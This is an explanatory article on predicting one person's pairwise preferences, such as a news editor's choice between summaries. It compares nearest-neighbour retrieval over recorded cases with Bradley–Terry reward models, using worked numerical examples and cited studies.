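# Predicting one person's preferences: retrieving past choices or learning a reward model

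## What does it mean to reproduce one person's preferences?

Predicting one person's preferences means guessing which of two options they will choose, based on their past choices. The problem arises in recommender systems, scheduling software and the training of language models. For example, suppose an editor at a news site sees two machine-written summaries of each article and picks one to publish. After some months, her employer has a log of three hundred picks and wants a program that will make the next pick as she would.

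The editor is the *rater*, the one person whose choices the program records and tries to predict. In a *comparison*, she sees two options and the program records which one she chooses. A *case* is one recorded comparison with its context. Here, a case consists of the article, the two summaries and her choice. Her cases together form the *case base*. Most methods in this field work on the summaries' *features*, which are numbers that describe an option, rather than on the summaries themselves. A person may define these by hand (for example, word count or the number of people named), or a neural network may produce them, in which case the list of numbers is called an *embedding*.

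Two methods can turn this log into a prediction. Retrieval keeps all the recorded comparisons. When a new comparison arrives, it finds the most similar past ones and predicts the choice the editor made most often in them. If the editor chose the shorter summary in seven of the ten most similar cases, the program predicts the shorter summary.

A *reward model* is a function, fitted to the log in advance, that computes a numerical score from any option's features. The program scores both new summaries and predicts that the person will prefer the one with the higher score. It usually also gives a probability for that prediction, which grows with the gap between the scores, using the Bradley–Terry formula.

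### Why other people's choices are a poor substitute

Three hundred choices is a short record by the standards of machine learning. Pooling the logs of many raters provides more data, but fitting one model to all of them can cancel out opposing preferences. Suppose the editor always takes the shorter summary and a colleague always takes the longer. Length alone predicts each person's choices perfectly. If a single reward model is fitted to both logs, half the cases push the weight on length down and half push it up by the same amount, so the best fit is a weight of zero. The pooled model then scores every pair as a tie and predicts either person's choices no better than chance.

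If we add a third person who likes long summaries, the pooled model favours length and gets two raters right every time and the editor wrong every time. Its average accuracy rises to 67%, while its accuracy for the editor falls to zero. An average is therefore of little use here unless it is reported with the figure for each rater.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, measured how far this happens in three datasets by checking how often the majority's choice matched each user's own. In the first, whose simulated users were deliberately given opposing tastes, the majority matched each user only 51% to 59% of the time, much as in the two-person example. In the second, with eight simulated users, the match ranged from 93% for one user down to 33% for another, which is worse than chance. The third dataset contains the choices of real people, the five most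 active annotators in a collection of Reddit posts with paired summaries. At least one of them dissented on 49% of the pairs, yet the majority still matched each annotator 81% to 87% of the time. The most severe mismatches therefore occurred in simulated data. Pooling the real annotators' choices lost some accuracy, but not a great deal, and five people judging summaries are weak evidence for what would happen elsewhere.

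### Three different targets

"What the editor prefers" can mean at least three things. The first is her next recorded choice, the button she will press. The second is her settled preference, the summary she would pick most of the time if someone could ask her the same question repeatedly without her remembering. Her recorded choice can differ from her settled preference when she misreads a summary or presses the wrong button, and the probability that they differ is the *noise rate*. The third is what she would endorse on reflection. She may always take the shorter summary, yet agree that she should have taken the longer one once somebody points out that the short ones keep omitting the police's denial.

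We can use choice data to directly test only predictions of the next recorded choice. Comparing a prediction with a held-out click shows whether the prediction was wrong, but concluding that the person clicked by mistake requires further assumptions.

To infer settled preferences from clicks, a modeller has to assume something about how people err. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) assumed, rather than measured, that a person answers at random 10% of the time. A random answer to a two-way question is right half the time, so this implies an error rate of about 5% even when one option is plainly better. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that inferred preferences depend heavily on such assumptions. They cite earlier work showing that behaviour alone, even with a bias towards simple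 explanations, cannot rule out that a person always acts against their own preferences. Nobody believes this of the editor, but the reason for rejecting it has to come from something other than her log.

She may also have no settled preference for some pairs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct many preferences at the moment of choosing, from reasons and values that do not always trade off against each other. If one summary is more accurate and the other far easier to read, she may find neither better without finding them equal. They grant that in narrow settings, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people usually know how to weigh one thing against another. Picking summaries for one news site is probably narrow enough for the idea of a settled preference to be useful, at least for most pairs.

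Past choices are even weaker evidence of what a person would judge best on reflection. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treats revealed preferences (those read off from behaviour) and ideal preferences as separate goals for an AI system, and argues that studying what people do cannot settle what they ought to do, because they may be mistaken. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise notes that a person may click a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values. Evidence about reflective judgment has to come from another source, such as showing the editor what she missed and asking her again.

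Scoring predictors by their accuracy on recorded choices therefore rewards them for reproducing a person's habits, including any mistakes. Suppose the editor keeps picking the short summary, although on reflection she would want the police's denial kept in. A program that predicts the choice she would make on reflection loses a point each time, while one that copies her habit gains a point.

### How to tell whether a prediction is any good

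The usual test has the program learn from some of the rater's comparisons and counts how often it predicts the rater's choices in the rest. The count means little without another figure to compare it with.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually full set of points of comparison. In the study, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, choosing the first reply, the second, or neutral. Each annotator judged 100 pairs per task. A language model was then given up to eight examples from a pool of 40 of those judgments and predicted the other 60.

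The lowest baseline is chance, which is 33.3% with three possible answers. The next is a model with no information about the annotator. When He and colleagues gave the language model the same task without any examples from the annotator, it scored 45.2% on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness. People agree about many pairs, so a good part of any score comes from general knowledge of what people like. With the annotator's own examples, the average scores rose to 48.0% and 51.0%. These averages cover every combination of model, type of example and number of examples in the study, including weak ones. The combination that He and colleagues recommend, which also gave the model the annotators' spoken explanations, scored 58.1% and 55.8%.

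A gain over the uninformed judge could still come from seeing any examples at all. To check, He and colleagues swapped in another annotator's examples and kept everything else the same. On the pairs where they could compare the two, accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness. So a few points of accuracy did come from information about the particular person.

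The *own-majority baseline* was much harder to beat. It always predicts the rater's most frequent label, regardless of the options. If someone answers "neutral" to 60 of 100 questions, the baseline is right 60% of the time. On average, the language model with personal examples scored 1.9 points below the baseline on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. This is partly because 43.9% of the harmlessness labels were neutral. The editor has no neutral button, and if the program shuffles which summary appears on the left, predicting her most common label will be right only about half the time, which is no better than chance. The baseline is a meaningful test when a label has a meaning of its own, and any study that offers "neutral" or "no preference" should report it.

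Sixty held-out pairs is also a small sample. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error for a single rater is about 6.5 points, so a lead of three or four points on one person could easily be due to chance. The averages over 21 annotators per task are less noisy, but they don't describe any individual annotator.

All these yardsticks show how much a predictor has gained. *Test–retest agreement*, how often the rater gives the same answer when asked the same question again, shows roughly how much more it could gain. If the editor repeats her answers only 85% of the time, a program that matches 84% of her recorded choices has little room to improve, but it would have much more if she were perfectly consistent. (The discussion of contradictory records covers how to calculate the exact ceiling.) Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy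 and the rater's consistency, and they guess that human consistency does not exceed 90%. If we use 90% as the ceiling and the majority's label in place of the pooled model's prediction, a personal method could gain between three and nine percentage points on the five Reddit annotators.

This is only a guess, though, because the Reddit data contain no repeated questions from which to compute the figure, and the simulated users are perfectly consistent by construction. He and colleagues list a delayed retest among the measurements their study omits. A score of 58% on their task might therefore be mediocre or close to the best anyone could do, and there is no way to tell from their data.

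### Where the two methods come from

Retrieval comes from *case-based reasoning*, a branch of AI that solves a new problem by finding a similar old one. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) traces the field to Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding, published in 1982, and describes CYRUS as possibly the first case-based reasoning system. Janet Kolodner built CYRUS in Schank's group at Yale and described it in 1983. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

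Aamodt and Plaza also described the cycle that textbooks still teach: retrieve, reuse, revise, retain. When a new pair of summaries arrives, the program retrieves the most similar cases and reuses the editor's choices in them as its prediction. The editor then makes her own pick, and the program revises the prediction if it was wrong. It retains the new case, which it can use for the next question without refitting.

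By their definitions, however, a program that only compares lists of numbers is doing "instance-based" reasoning, a simpler relative of case-based reasoning. They expect a typical case to have a richer internal structure, and a typical case-based system to adapt an old solution to new circumstances, as a physician adjusts a previous patient's treatment. When the whole solution is "left" or "right", there is almost nothing to adapt, so most of the retrieval methods that matter for pairwise choices are instance-based.

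By the 1990s, researchers were already asking whether to store one person's choices or fit a function to them. Broos and Branting (1994), in *Compositional Instance-Based Learning*, predicted choices between pairs from stored pairs and let the program chain them: if the rater took A over B and B over C, it could infer A over C. This was consistently more accurate than copying the choice from the single nearest stored pair. Branting and Broos (1997), in *Automated acquisition of user preferences*, used simulated preferences to compare such methods with decision trees and with perceptrons, which learn a weight for each feature and closely resemble a simple reward model. They also put the chaining method and decision trees into software that astronomers used to schedule observations, where both quickly became accurate enough to be useful.

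Reward learning from comparisons predates the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, where accounts of it often start. They credit earlier work, in particular studies from 2012 and 2014 that followed the same basic approach on much smaller problems with hand-made features, and their statistical model dates from 1952. Their contribution was to apply the approach at a larger scale. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and marked the better one, several hundred to several thousand times per task. A neural network learned to score behaviour from those marks, and a second learning process trained the agent to earn high scores. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

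In that experiment, predicting the contractors' answers was only a means of training the agent, which is still what most reward models are for. But the model learned from a case base, a database in which each entry held two clips and the judgment a person had made between them.

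## How does retrieval predict a choice from recorded cases?

Retrieval is based on the assumption that a person will make similar choices when facing similar questions. The program therefore needs a way to measure how similar two questions are and a rule for combining the choices it finds.

Suppose the editor picks summaries for two kinds of article, news reports and technical explainers. Each summary has two features, brevity and depth, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For each recorded comparison, the program subtracts the features of the summary she rejected from those of the summary she chose to get the *difference vector*. If she chose a summary with brevity 0.9 and depth 0.2 over one with brevity 0.3 and depth 0.6, the difference vector is (0.6, −0.4). The program also stores the kind of article as the context.

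When a new pair of summaries arrives, her choice is not yet known, so the program subtracts B's features from A's. It then compares the resulting vector with the stored ones using a *similarity function*, or *kernel*, which sets how much each stored case counts for the new pair. In the simplest form of *nearest-neighbour retrieval*, the k closest cases get one vote each and the rest get none.

*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) describes two common variants. In fixed-radius voting, every case within a set distance gets one vote, however many there are. In kernel voting, every case votes, and closer cases get more weight. The weight can also depend on other things, such as how recent the case is. Some systems instead give the retrieved cases to a language model, which makes the prediction.

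### Reading each case in both orders

Because every stored vector is chosen minus rejected, every case in the log is labelled as a win for the first option. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) sets out preference data this way, with a 1 beside every row. A program that copied the label of the nearest case would therefore always predict the first option.

To fix this, the program reads each case in either order. "The first summary won, and the difference was (0.6, −0.4)" records the same event as "the second summary won, and the difference was (−0.6, 0.4)". The program uses whichever reading is closer to the new question. The case counts as a vote for A if that is the original reading and for B if it is the reversed one.

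This also ensures that the order of the two options doesn't change the prediction. If a program gives summary A a 70% chance when A appears first, it should give A a 70% chance when A appears second. Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, state the condition as g(x, x′) = −g(x′, x), where g measures how strongly the rater prefers the first option to the second. They point out that training an ordinary classifier on every comparison in both orders encourages this symmetry but doesn't guarantee it. Training this way also doubles the data. Averaging the classifier's outputs for the two orders does guarantee the symmetry.

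Nearest-neighbour voting has the symmetry without averaging. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the new vector, so the program finds the same cases at the same distances, each in its opposite reading. The only exception is a tied vote, where a rule such as "if the votes are equal, answer A" would make the prediction depend on which summary came first.

Each case should vote only once, using whichever of its two readings is closer to the new case. If both readings could vote, a large enough k would include both readings of every case, and the votes would cancel out. The sign of the inner product d·v shows which reading is closer, where d is the new vector, v is the stored one, and d·v is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The squared distance from d to v is |d|² + |v|² − 2d·v, and the squared distance to the reversed case is |d|² + |v|² + 2d·v. A positive inner product therefore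 means a vote for A, and a negative one means a vote for B.

### A worked example with six cases

Suppose the log holds three news cases, in which the editor chose the briefer summary, and three technical cases, in which she chose the deeper one. She now has to choose between summaries A and B of another technical article. A minus B is (0.5, −0.5), so A is briefer and B is deeper. Based on her past choices for technical articles, she will probably choose B.

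| Case | Article | Chosen minus rejected | Distance to closer reading | Vote | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | News | (0.6, −0.4) | 0.14 | A | +0.50 |
| 2 | News | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.00 | A | +0.50 |
| 3 | News | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.32 | A | +0.30 |
| 4 | Technical | (−0.5, 0.6) | 0.10 | B | −0.55 |
| 5 | Technical | (−0.3, 0.5) | 0.20 | B | −0.40 |
| 6 | Technical | (−0.4, 0.4) | 0.14 | B | −0.40 |

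If the program ignores the kind of article and uses only the nearest case, it finds case 2, whose difference vector matches exactly, and wrongly predicts A. If it searches only the technical cases, all three are closest when reversed, and all three give B.

Searching only one kind of article discards half the log. An alternative is to use every case but give less weight to those from the other context. Suppose each case contributes its inner product from the table, multiplied by 0.2 if it comes from the other kind of article. Before weighting, the news cases add up to +1.30 and the technical cases to −1.35. For the technical question, the total is 0.2 × 1.30 − 1.35 = −1.09, so the prediction is B. If the same two summaries accompanied a news report, the total would be 1.30 − 0.2 × 1.35 = +1.03, and the prediction would be A.

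Without the discount, the total is −0.05 in both contexts, so the program would answer B for both news and technical articles, which is wrong for news. A linear reward model that used only brevity and depth would have the same problem, since cases 2 and 6 point in exactly opposite directions.

The 0.2 is arbitrary here. In practice, someone would set it by testing several values on choices held out from the log. If the editor's taste were the same for both kinds of article, any discount would give useful evidence too little weight.

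Another option is to rank the features by importance. In *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (2024), the user specifies which aspects of a case matter most. In one example, two equally near cases have different outcomes, and the program follows the one that is closer on the high-priority aspects. For the editor, the kind of article could have priority over the difference vector. Ranking avoids choosing a number like 0.2, but someone must know in advance which aspects should have priority.

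### How many neighbours should vote?

The choice of k can also change the prediction. If the program ignores context in the six cases, k = 1 gives A and k = 2 gives a tie. With k = 3, the result depends on whether case 1 or case 6 takes third place, since they are equally far away. With k = 5, the answer is B, and with k = 6 the vote is tied again.

Chen and Shah explain that a small k makes the prediction sensitive to individual mistakes, while a larger k brings in cases that are less like the new question, in which the editor's real preference may be different. Suppose she presses the wrong button 10% of the time, independently, and her real preference is the same in all the neighbouring cases. A single neighbour then gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the majority of three 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9% of the time.

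In Chen and Shah's theory, halving the allowed error in the estimated chance that she chooses A requires about four times as many neighbours, all close enough to the new question that her preference hardly changes. A log of three hundred choices, divided among several kinds of article, may not contain that many. Chen and Shah acknowledge that the quantities in such guarantees are hard to estimate from real data, so the practical way to choose k is to try several values on held-out choices.

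Results from film recommendation suggest that small values of k are worth trying. *ReflectRec* (2026) tested neighbour methods on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and counted how often the target film appeared among the top ten recommendations. On the smaller dataset, a method that looks for similar viewers succeeded 38.9% of the time with 20 neighbours and 22.9% with 80. On the larger dataset, a method that looks for similar films fell from 7.9% to 1.1% when k rose from 5 to 10. Both methods draw on many people's ratings, so these figures don't show which k would suit the editor.

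According to *Theoretically Sound Item Similarity Measures for Recommender Systems* (2026), recommender researchers first discarded less similar items to make prediction faster without losing much accuracy. More recently they have done it to improve accuracy, because keeping fewer similar items (a lower k) can give better predictions. When more items are kept, many weakly similar ones can together outweigh a few strongly similar ones.

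### What counts as similar

The distance between two cases depends on the units used for each feature. If the program measured brevity in words and left depth on its scale from 0 to 1, a difference of 50 words would outweigh any possible difference in depth. Programs usually avoid this by putting all the features on comparable scales, but this gives them equal importance, which may not match the editor's priorities.

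Inner products create a different problem, because they grow with the size of the stored difference. In the table, case 1 counts as much as case 2, although case 2 matches the question exactly. If case 1 were twice as large, (1.2, −0.8), it would count twice as much despite being further from the question. Kernel weights based on distance avoid this. Chen and Shah give the example of the Gaussian kernel, exp(−½(distance/h)²), where h controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. With h = 0.2 and the same discount for context, case 2 has the largest weight before the discount, but 85% of the total weight still goes to B.

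Difference vectors also discard information. A choice between summaries of 100 and 200 words has the same difference in length as one between 900 and 1,000 words, although the editor might care about the extra hundred only in the first. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, give a formula that can avoid this by comparing the options themselves. Let k(x, y) be any measure of similarity between two options. The similarity between the pair (u, v) and the pair (u′, v′) is then

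k(u, u′) + k(v, v′) − k(u, v′) − k(v, u′).

The first two terms measure how well the pairs match in the order given, and the last two measure how well they match when one pair is reversed. Swapping the options in either pair changes the sign, as it should. If k is an ordinary inner product, the formula reduces to the inner product of the two difference vectors, which is the vote in the six-case example. If k is almost zero for summaries whose lengths differ by several hundred words, all four terms are close to zero, and the choice between the two long summaries has almost no influence on the predicted choice between the short ones.

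Houlsby and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that every option has a hidden score, so it cannot represent a person who consistently prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Chau and colleagues drop that assumption and multiply the similarities instead: k(u, u′)k(v, v′) − k(u, v′)k(v, u′). When the similarity falls to zero for unlike options, a case counts only if both of its options resemble those in the new question. This can capture a detail that changes the person's criterion in only some comparisons. Their formula performed better than the hidden-score formula on every real dataset they tried. However, fewer cases will match on both options, which is a drawback when the log is short.

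### When to abstain

Nearest-neighbour retrieval always finds a nearest case, even if it is nothing like the question. Suppose A is longer and shallower than B, so that A minus B is (−0.5, −0.5). All six recorded choices traded brevity against depth, so none of them resembles this one. The closest reading, case 3 reversed, is 0.71 away, compared with 0.32 for the most distant case in the table. A program with a maximum distance of, say, 0.4 would find no usable evidence and could leave the choice to the editor.

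Chen and Shah note that Alhazen described nearest-neighbour classification in his *Book of Optics* in the early eleventh century, as an account of how people recognise objects, and already allowed for rejecting an object too different from anything known. Their own formal definition of fixed-radius voting assigns the label 0 when the neighbourhood is empty. This simplifies the mathematics, but a program for the editor that did the same would always choose the same side when it had no evidence.

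A close vote is another reason to abstain. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes a function that takes two options and returns the strength of the preference between them, with values near zero marking a hard decision. The weighted total can serve the same purpose. If the editor received her first sports article, all six cases would come from another context, and the total for (0.5, −0.5) would be 0.2 × 1.30 − 0.2 × 1.35 = −0.01, which is so close to zero that reporting it as a prediction of B would be misleading.

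When a program abstains, it can ask the editor and save her answer as a new case. Abstaining also makes the program look more accurate because it skips the hard questions, so its accuracy means little without the number of questions it answered.

### Inferring an ideal option from the neighbours

Voting over the neighbouring choices predicts only whether the person would choose A or B. Preference-based case-based reasoning instead uses those choices to estimate the person's ideal option, then ranks every available option by its distance from that ideal.

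Hüllermeier and Schlegel (2011), in *Preference-Based CBR*, developed the method because traditional case-based reasoning stores each problem with its correct solution, and many problems, such as finding a recipe for a vegetarian pasta dish, have no single correct solution. Even when a best recipe exists, a cook who has tried only three can't know whether it is among them, but can still say which of any two tasted better. They therefore store statements of the form "for problem x, y is better than y′". The editor's log already has this form, with the article as x and the two summaries as y and y′.

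For a new problem, the program retrieves the comparisons attached to the most similar past problems. It assumes that the person has some ideal solution, y\*, and is more likely to choose whichever option lies closer to it. If Δ is the distance between two solutions, the chance of choosing y over y′ is

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Δ(y′, y\*) − Δ(y, y\*)])).

When the two options are equally far from the ideal, the chance is 50%. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses the closer option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and the error rate falls toward zero as β grows. The program searches for the y\* and β that make the retrieved choices most probable. It starts from a solution close to the chosen options and far from the rejected ones, then makes small changes as long as they improve the fit.

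Suppose that for three similar articles the editor chose 180 words over 90, 200 over 320, and 160 over 110, and she now has to choose between 210 and 350. She chose the longer version twice and the shorter once, so a vote on "longer or shorter" would predict 350. But any ideal length between 135 and 260 words explains all three choices, and every length in that range is closer to 210 than to 350. The ideal-solution model would therefore predict 210, because it can represent a preference for a medium length, which a vote on direction cannot.

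Three comparisons still leave a wide range of possible ideals. Since one ideal explains every choice, the fit keeps improving as β rises, and the estimated probabilities approach 0% and 100%, which makes them look falsely certain. With so few comparisons, someone would have to limit β.

Hüllermeier and Schlegel tested the method by predicting which of six groups of emotions applied to 30-second song clips, described by 72 features of rhythm and timbre. The program based each prediction on the three nearest songs. A simulation then compared its answer with 7, 15 or 30 randomly generated alternatives and stored the results as a new case. Ordinary nearest-neighbour prediction, which received the correct answer for every past song, did slightly better, but the gap narrowed as the number of comparisons per song increased.

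This is a respectable result for a method that never received the correct answer, but the conditions were favourable. The simulation generated the comparisons from the same formula that the program was fitting, so the model was certain to have the correct form. With six groups there are only 64 possible answers, and the program had up to 30 comparisons for each song. The editor makes one comparison per article, so three neighbouring articles would provide three comparisons, while three neighbouring songs provided at least 21.

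In a second paper, *Preference-based CBR*, Hüllermeier and Cheng (2013) extend the method to situations where the program can ask for more comparisons. One of their examples is text summarisation, where judging a candidate takes time because somebody has to read it. The program proposes a summary, changes it by adding, removing or altering a sentence, and asks the user which version is better. It keeps the preferred version, stores the answer and uses all the answers so far to choose the next change.

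Abdel-Aziz, Cheng and colleagues (2013), in a third paper with that title, tested this search on two problems. In the first, the program looked for the molecule that would bind best to a protein, with 588 proteins and 38 candidate molecules. It was limited to five comparisons per protein, and a computer program's binding scores replaced a human expert's answers. In the second, it completed a pizza from three given toppings, with a set of recipes from a website as the target. In both, the search improved as the program solved more problems, while a search that picked its next candidate at random did not.

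Random search is easy to beat. Abdel-Aziz and colleagues call it a very simple strategy, chosen to isolate the effect of using stored preferences. Neither their experiments nor the one with songs used a real person's choices. These experiments also did not compare the method with a plain vote over the same comparisons or with a single reward model, so it is unclear whether estimating an ideal is worth the extra work for someone like the editor. Abdel-Aziz and colleagues add that the method depends on a good measure of distance between solutions, and suggest learning this measure from data.

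### Retrieving similar people instead of similar cases

Retrieval can also use the rankings of other people with similar tastes. In an example from Hüllermeier and Schlegel, four people rank four coffee drinks, and the program must predict the ranking of a fifth person, Mary. If it uses only the ranking of Anne, who is most like Mary, it predicts that Mary will put cappuccino first. If it adds up points from all four rankings, latte comes first and cappuccino second. As with cases, the prediction depends on how many neighbours the program uses.

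In *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, Ha and Haddawy (1998) wanted to spare people long interviews about their preferences. Their program asks a new user a few questions, finds the recorded person with the closest preferences, and uses that person's preferences to fill in the user's remaining ones. They measure closeness by *probabilistic distance*, the chance that two people would rank a randomly chosen pair of options differently. Suppose Xaviera ranks a blues pub first, a film second and a basketball game third, while Yvette ranks the basketball game first, the pub second and the film third. They disagree on two of the three pairs, so their distance is 2/3.

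When the program knows only part of someone's ranking, many complete rankings remain possible. There are usually far too many to check them all, so the program averages the distance over a random sample.

Ha and Haddawy tried this in MovieFinder, a film recommender. They recorded ten graduate students' full preferences over 50 films, then simulated interviewing one of the students again. As the answers accumulated, the set of closest matches shrank until only students with the same preferences were left. Because the student's own record was among the ten, an exact match was always available. The test showed that matching by distance could recover an identical record, but not that another person's preferences would be a good substitute.

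Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2001) later reported in *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II* that another film recommender, DIVA, was more accurate with the probabilistic distance than with the usual correlation between ratings. They also applied the measure to 38 students who had answered 42 questions about gambles on how long they would live. A utility function, which assigns each lifespan a numerical value for weighing the gambles, could fit all of a student's answers in only three cases. For each of the other students, the program added answers in random order as long as some utility function could still fit them all. Real records may therefore need some inconsistencies removed before a program can compare people's overall preferences in this way.

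Other people's records are most useful when the new user has answered very few questions. One answer about genre can rule out half of the candidates. But the method needs a collection of other people's preferences, and the editor's employer has only her log. Even with her colleagues' logs, the program would be guessing that she agrees with her nearest match on questions she has never answered.

### When the features leave out what matters

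Suppose the editor always chooses the summary that includes the police's denial. Brevity and depth don't measure whether a summary includes it, so two cases can have identical values for both and opposite outcomes. If the denial is equally likely to appear in the longer or the shorter summary, the editor will have chosen the longer one in about half of the neighbours, and no value of k will help.

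The failure is harder to notice when the missing feature correlates with a recorded one. If the longer summary contains the denial in 80% of pairs, the program will predict the longer summary and be right 80% of the time. In the other 20%, it will be wrong even though it has plenty of close neighbours and a clear majority among them, so neither test for abstaining will detect the mistake. More data will only make the 80% estimate more precise.

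Adding too many features also causes problems. In the six-case example, case 4 is 0.10 from the question. If we add an irrelevant feature, such as the number of commas, on which the two differ by 0.5, the distance rises to 0.51 and case 4 falls outside a neighbourhood of radius 0.4. An embedding has hundreds of features, and the denial may affect some of them, but an ordinary distance weights them all equally.

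Chen and Shah recommend looking at the neighbours behind each wrong prediction, which is easy with retrieval because the program can display them. If it wrongly predicts that the editor will choose the longer summary, she can read those cases and may notice that in all of them the longer summary contained the denial. Her employer can then add a feature that records whether a summary includes it. This works only if she can recognise what the cases have in common, which is harder when she has never put her reason for choosing into words.

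## How does a reward model learn from the same choices, and how different is it?

The first step of fitting a reward model is a vote among the recorded cases, even though scoring summaries looks quite different from searching for similar cases.

### From scores to probabilities

Fitting scores to choices requires a rule that connects them. The usual rule is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two summaries, the chance that the editor chooses A is

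P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is called the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Choices therefore determine the scores only up to an added constant, as noted in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). A score of 2.3 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

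The simplest reward model is linear. It multiplies brevity by one weight and depth by another, then adds the results. If w is the list of weights and v is a difference vector, the difference between the two scores is the inner product w·v. The program looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, which means maximising the log-likelihood

L(w) = Σ log σ(w·vᵢ),

where vᵢ is chosen minus rejected in case i. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse a reward of this form for language models, where the features usually come from a pretrained model with its last layer removed.

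To improve the weights, the program follows the gradient, the direction in which L rises fastest:

∇L(w) = Σ (1 − pᵢ) vᵢ, where pᵢ = σ(w·vᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the probability that the current weights give to the choice the editor made. Each case pushes the weights towards its difference vector. The push is strong when that probability is low and weakens as it rises.

### Fitting the six cases

In the six cases from the previous section, the editor chose the briefer summary for three news reports and the deeper one for three technical articles. In the new pair, A is briefer and B is deeper, with a difference of (0.5, −0.5).

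With both weights at zero, the model gives every choice a probability of one half, so the gradient is half the sum of the six difference vectors. The vectors add up to (0.3, 0.4), so one step of size 1 produces the weights (0.15, 0.20). A's lead over B is then 0.5 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.20 = −0.025, which gives A a 49.4% chance of being chosen. The model has no information about the kind of article, so it gives A a nearly even chance for both news and technical articles, although the editor has a clear preference in each.

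More training doesn't fix this, because cases 2 and 6 point in opposite directions, (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.4, 0.4), and no pair of weights can fit both.

Equal positive weights predict the other four choices correctly and leave cases 2 and 6 tied. Doubling those weights makes the four choices more probable without making the other two less probable, so the weights keep growing as long as training continues. The lead for the new pair approaches +0.24, or a 56% chance for A, so the prediction has switched from B to A but is still little better than a guess.

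The growing weights also falsely imply that the editor wants as much total brevity and depth as possible. Suppose A is both longer and shallower than B, with a difference of (−0.5, −0.5). Retrieval found no similar case and could abstain. The reward model's probability for A falls towards zero as training continues, so it gives a near-certain prediction for a kind of comparison that the log doesn't contain. The six cases are very weak evidence that the editor dislikes long, shallow summaries, though she may well dislike them.

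The usual remedy is to penalise large weights. If the program subtracts half the squared length of w from the log-likelihood, the fitted weights are about (0.16, 0.19). The predicted chance of A is then 49.6% for the original pair and 46% for the longer, shallower summary.

Zhu and colleagues describe more generally where such a model is reliable. If the true reward is linear, the error in the fitted weights is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of features to choices. Their bound counts errors in each direction in proportion to how much the recorded pairs vary in that direction, so it guarantees little where the pairs barely vary. In the six cases, the squared variation is about 37 times as large in the direction where brevity rises and depth falls as in the direction where both rise.

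### Adding the kind of article

This failure occurs because the features leave out context, here the kind of article. Adding it fixes the failure, but only if it changes how much brevity and depth count. As a separate feature it would have no effect, because both summaries are of the same article and the term cancels when the program subtracts one score from the other.

One way to do this is to add a second copy of both features, multiplied by +1 for news and −1 for technical articles. One step of size 1 from zero then gives weights of 0.15 and 0.20 on the original features and 1.35 and −1.30 on the copies. The total weights on brevity and depth are 1.50 and −1.10 for news, and −1.20 and 1.50 for technical articles. A's lead for the new pair is +1.30 on a news report and −1.35 on a technical article.

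| Reward model | Chance of A, news | Chance of A, technical |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity and depth, one step | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| Brevity and depth, trained indefinitely | 56% | 56% |
| Brevity and depth, penalised | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| With context terms, one step | 79% | 21% |

Scores that depend on context are common. For example, *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* models Alice's choices among a brownie, fruitcake and ice cream by giving each dessert a score that varies with the day. In both examples, someone had to know which part of the context mattered. A neural network that reads the whole article could learn this from the choices, but it would need much more data. The editor's log covers three hundred articles, whereas *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner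 of ChatGPT, on comparisons for 33,000 prompts.

### The first training step is a vote

After one step from zero, the weights are half the sum of the recorded difference vectors. For a new difference vector d, the predicted lead is therefore

w·d = ½ Σ vᵢ·d.

The terms vᵢ·d are the inner products that served as the cases' votes in the previous section. Without the discount for context, they added up to −0.05, half of which is the −0.025 above. So after one step, a linear reward model makes the same prediction as adding up every case's inner product without that discount.

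Adding context terms to the reward model doubles the inner product of two cases if they come from the same kind of article and makes it zero if they don't. For a technical article, one training step is then equivalent to a vote among only the technical cases.

Other discounts correspond to other feature scales. Multiplying the original features by √0.6 and the copies by √0.4 gives a case from the same context a weight of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 and a case from the other context a weight of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, the same discount used earlier. A's lead is half the weighted total, which gives A a 63% chance for news and 37% for technical articles.

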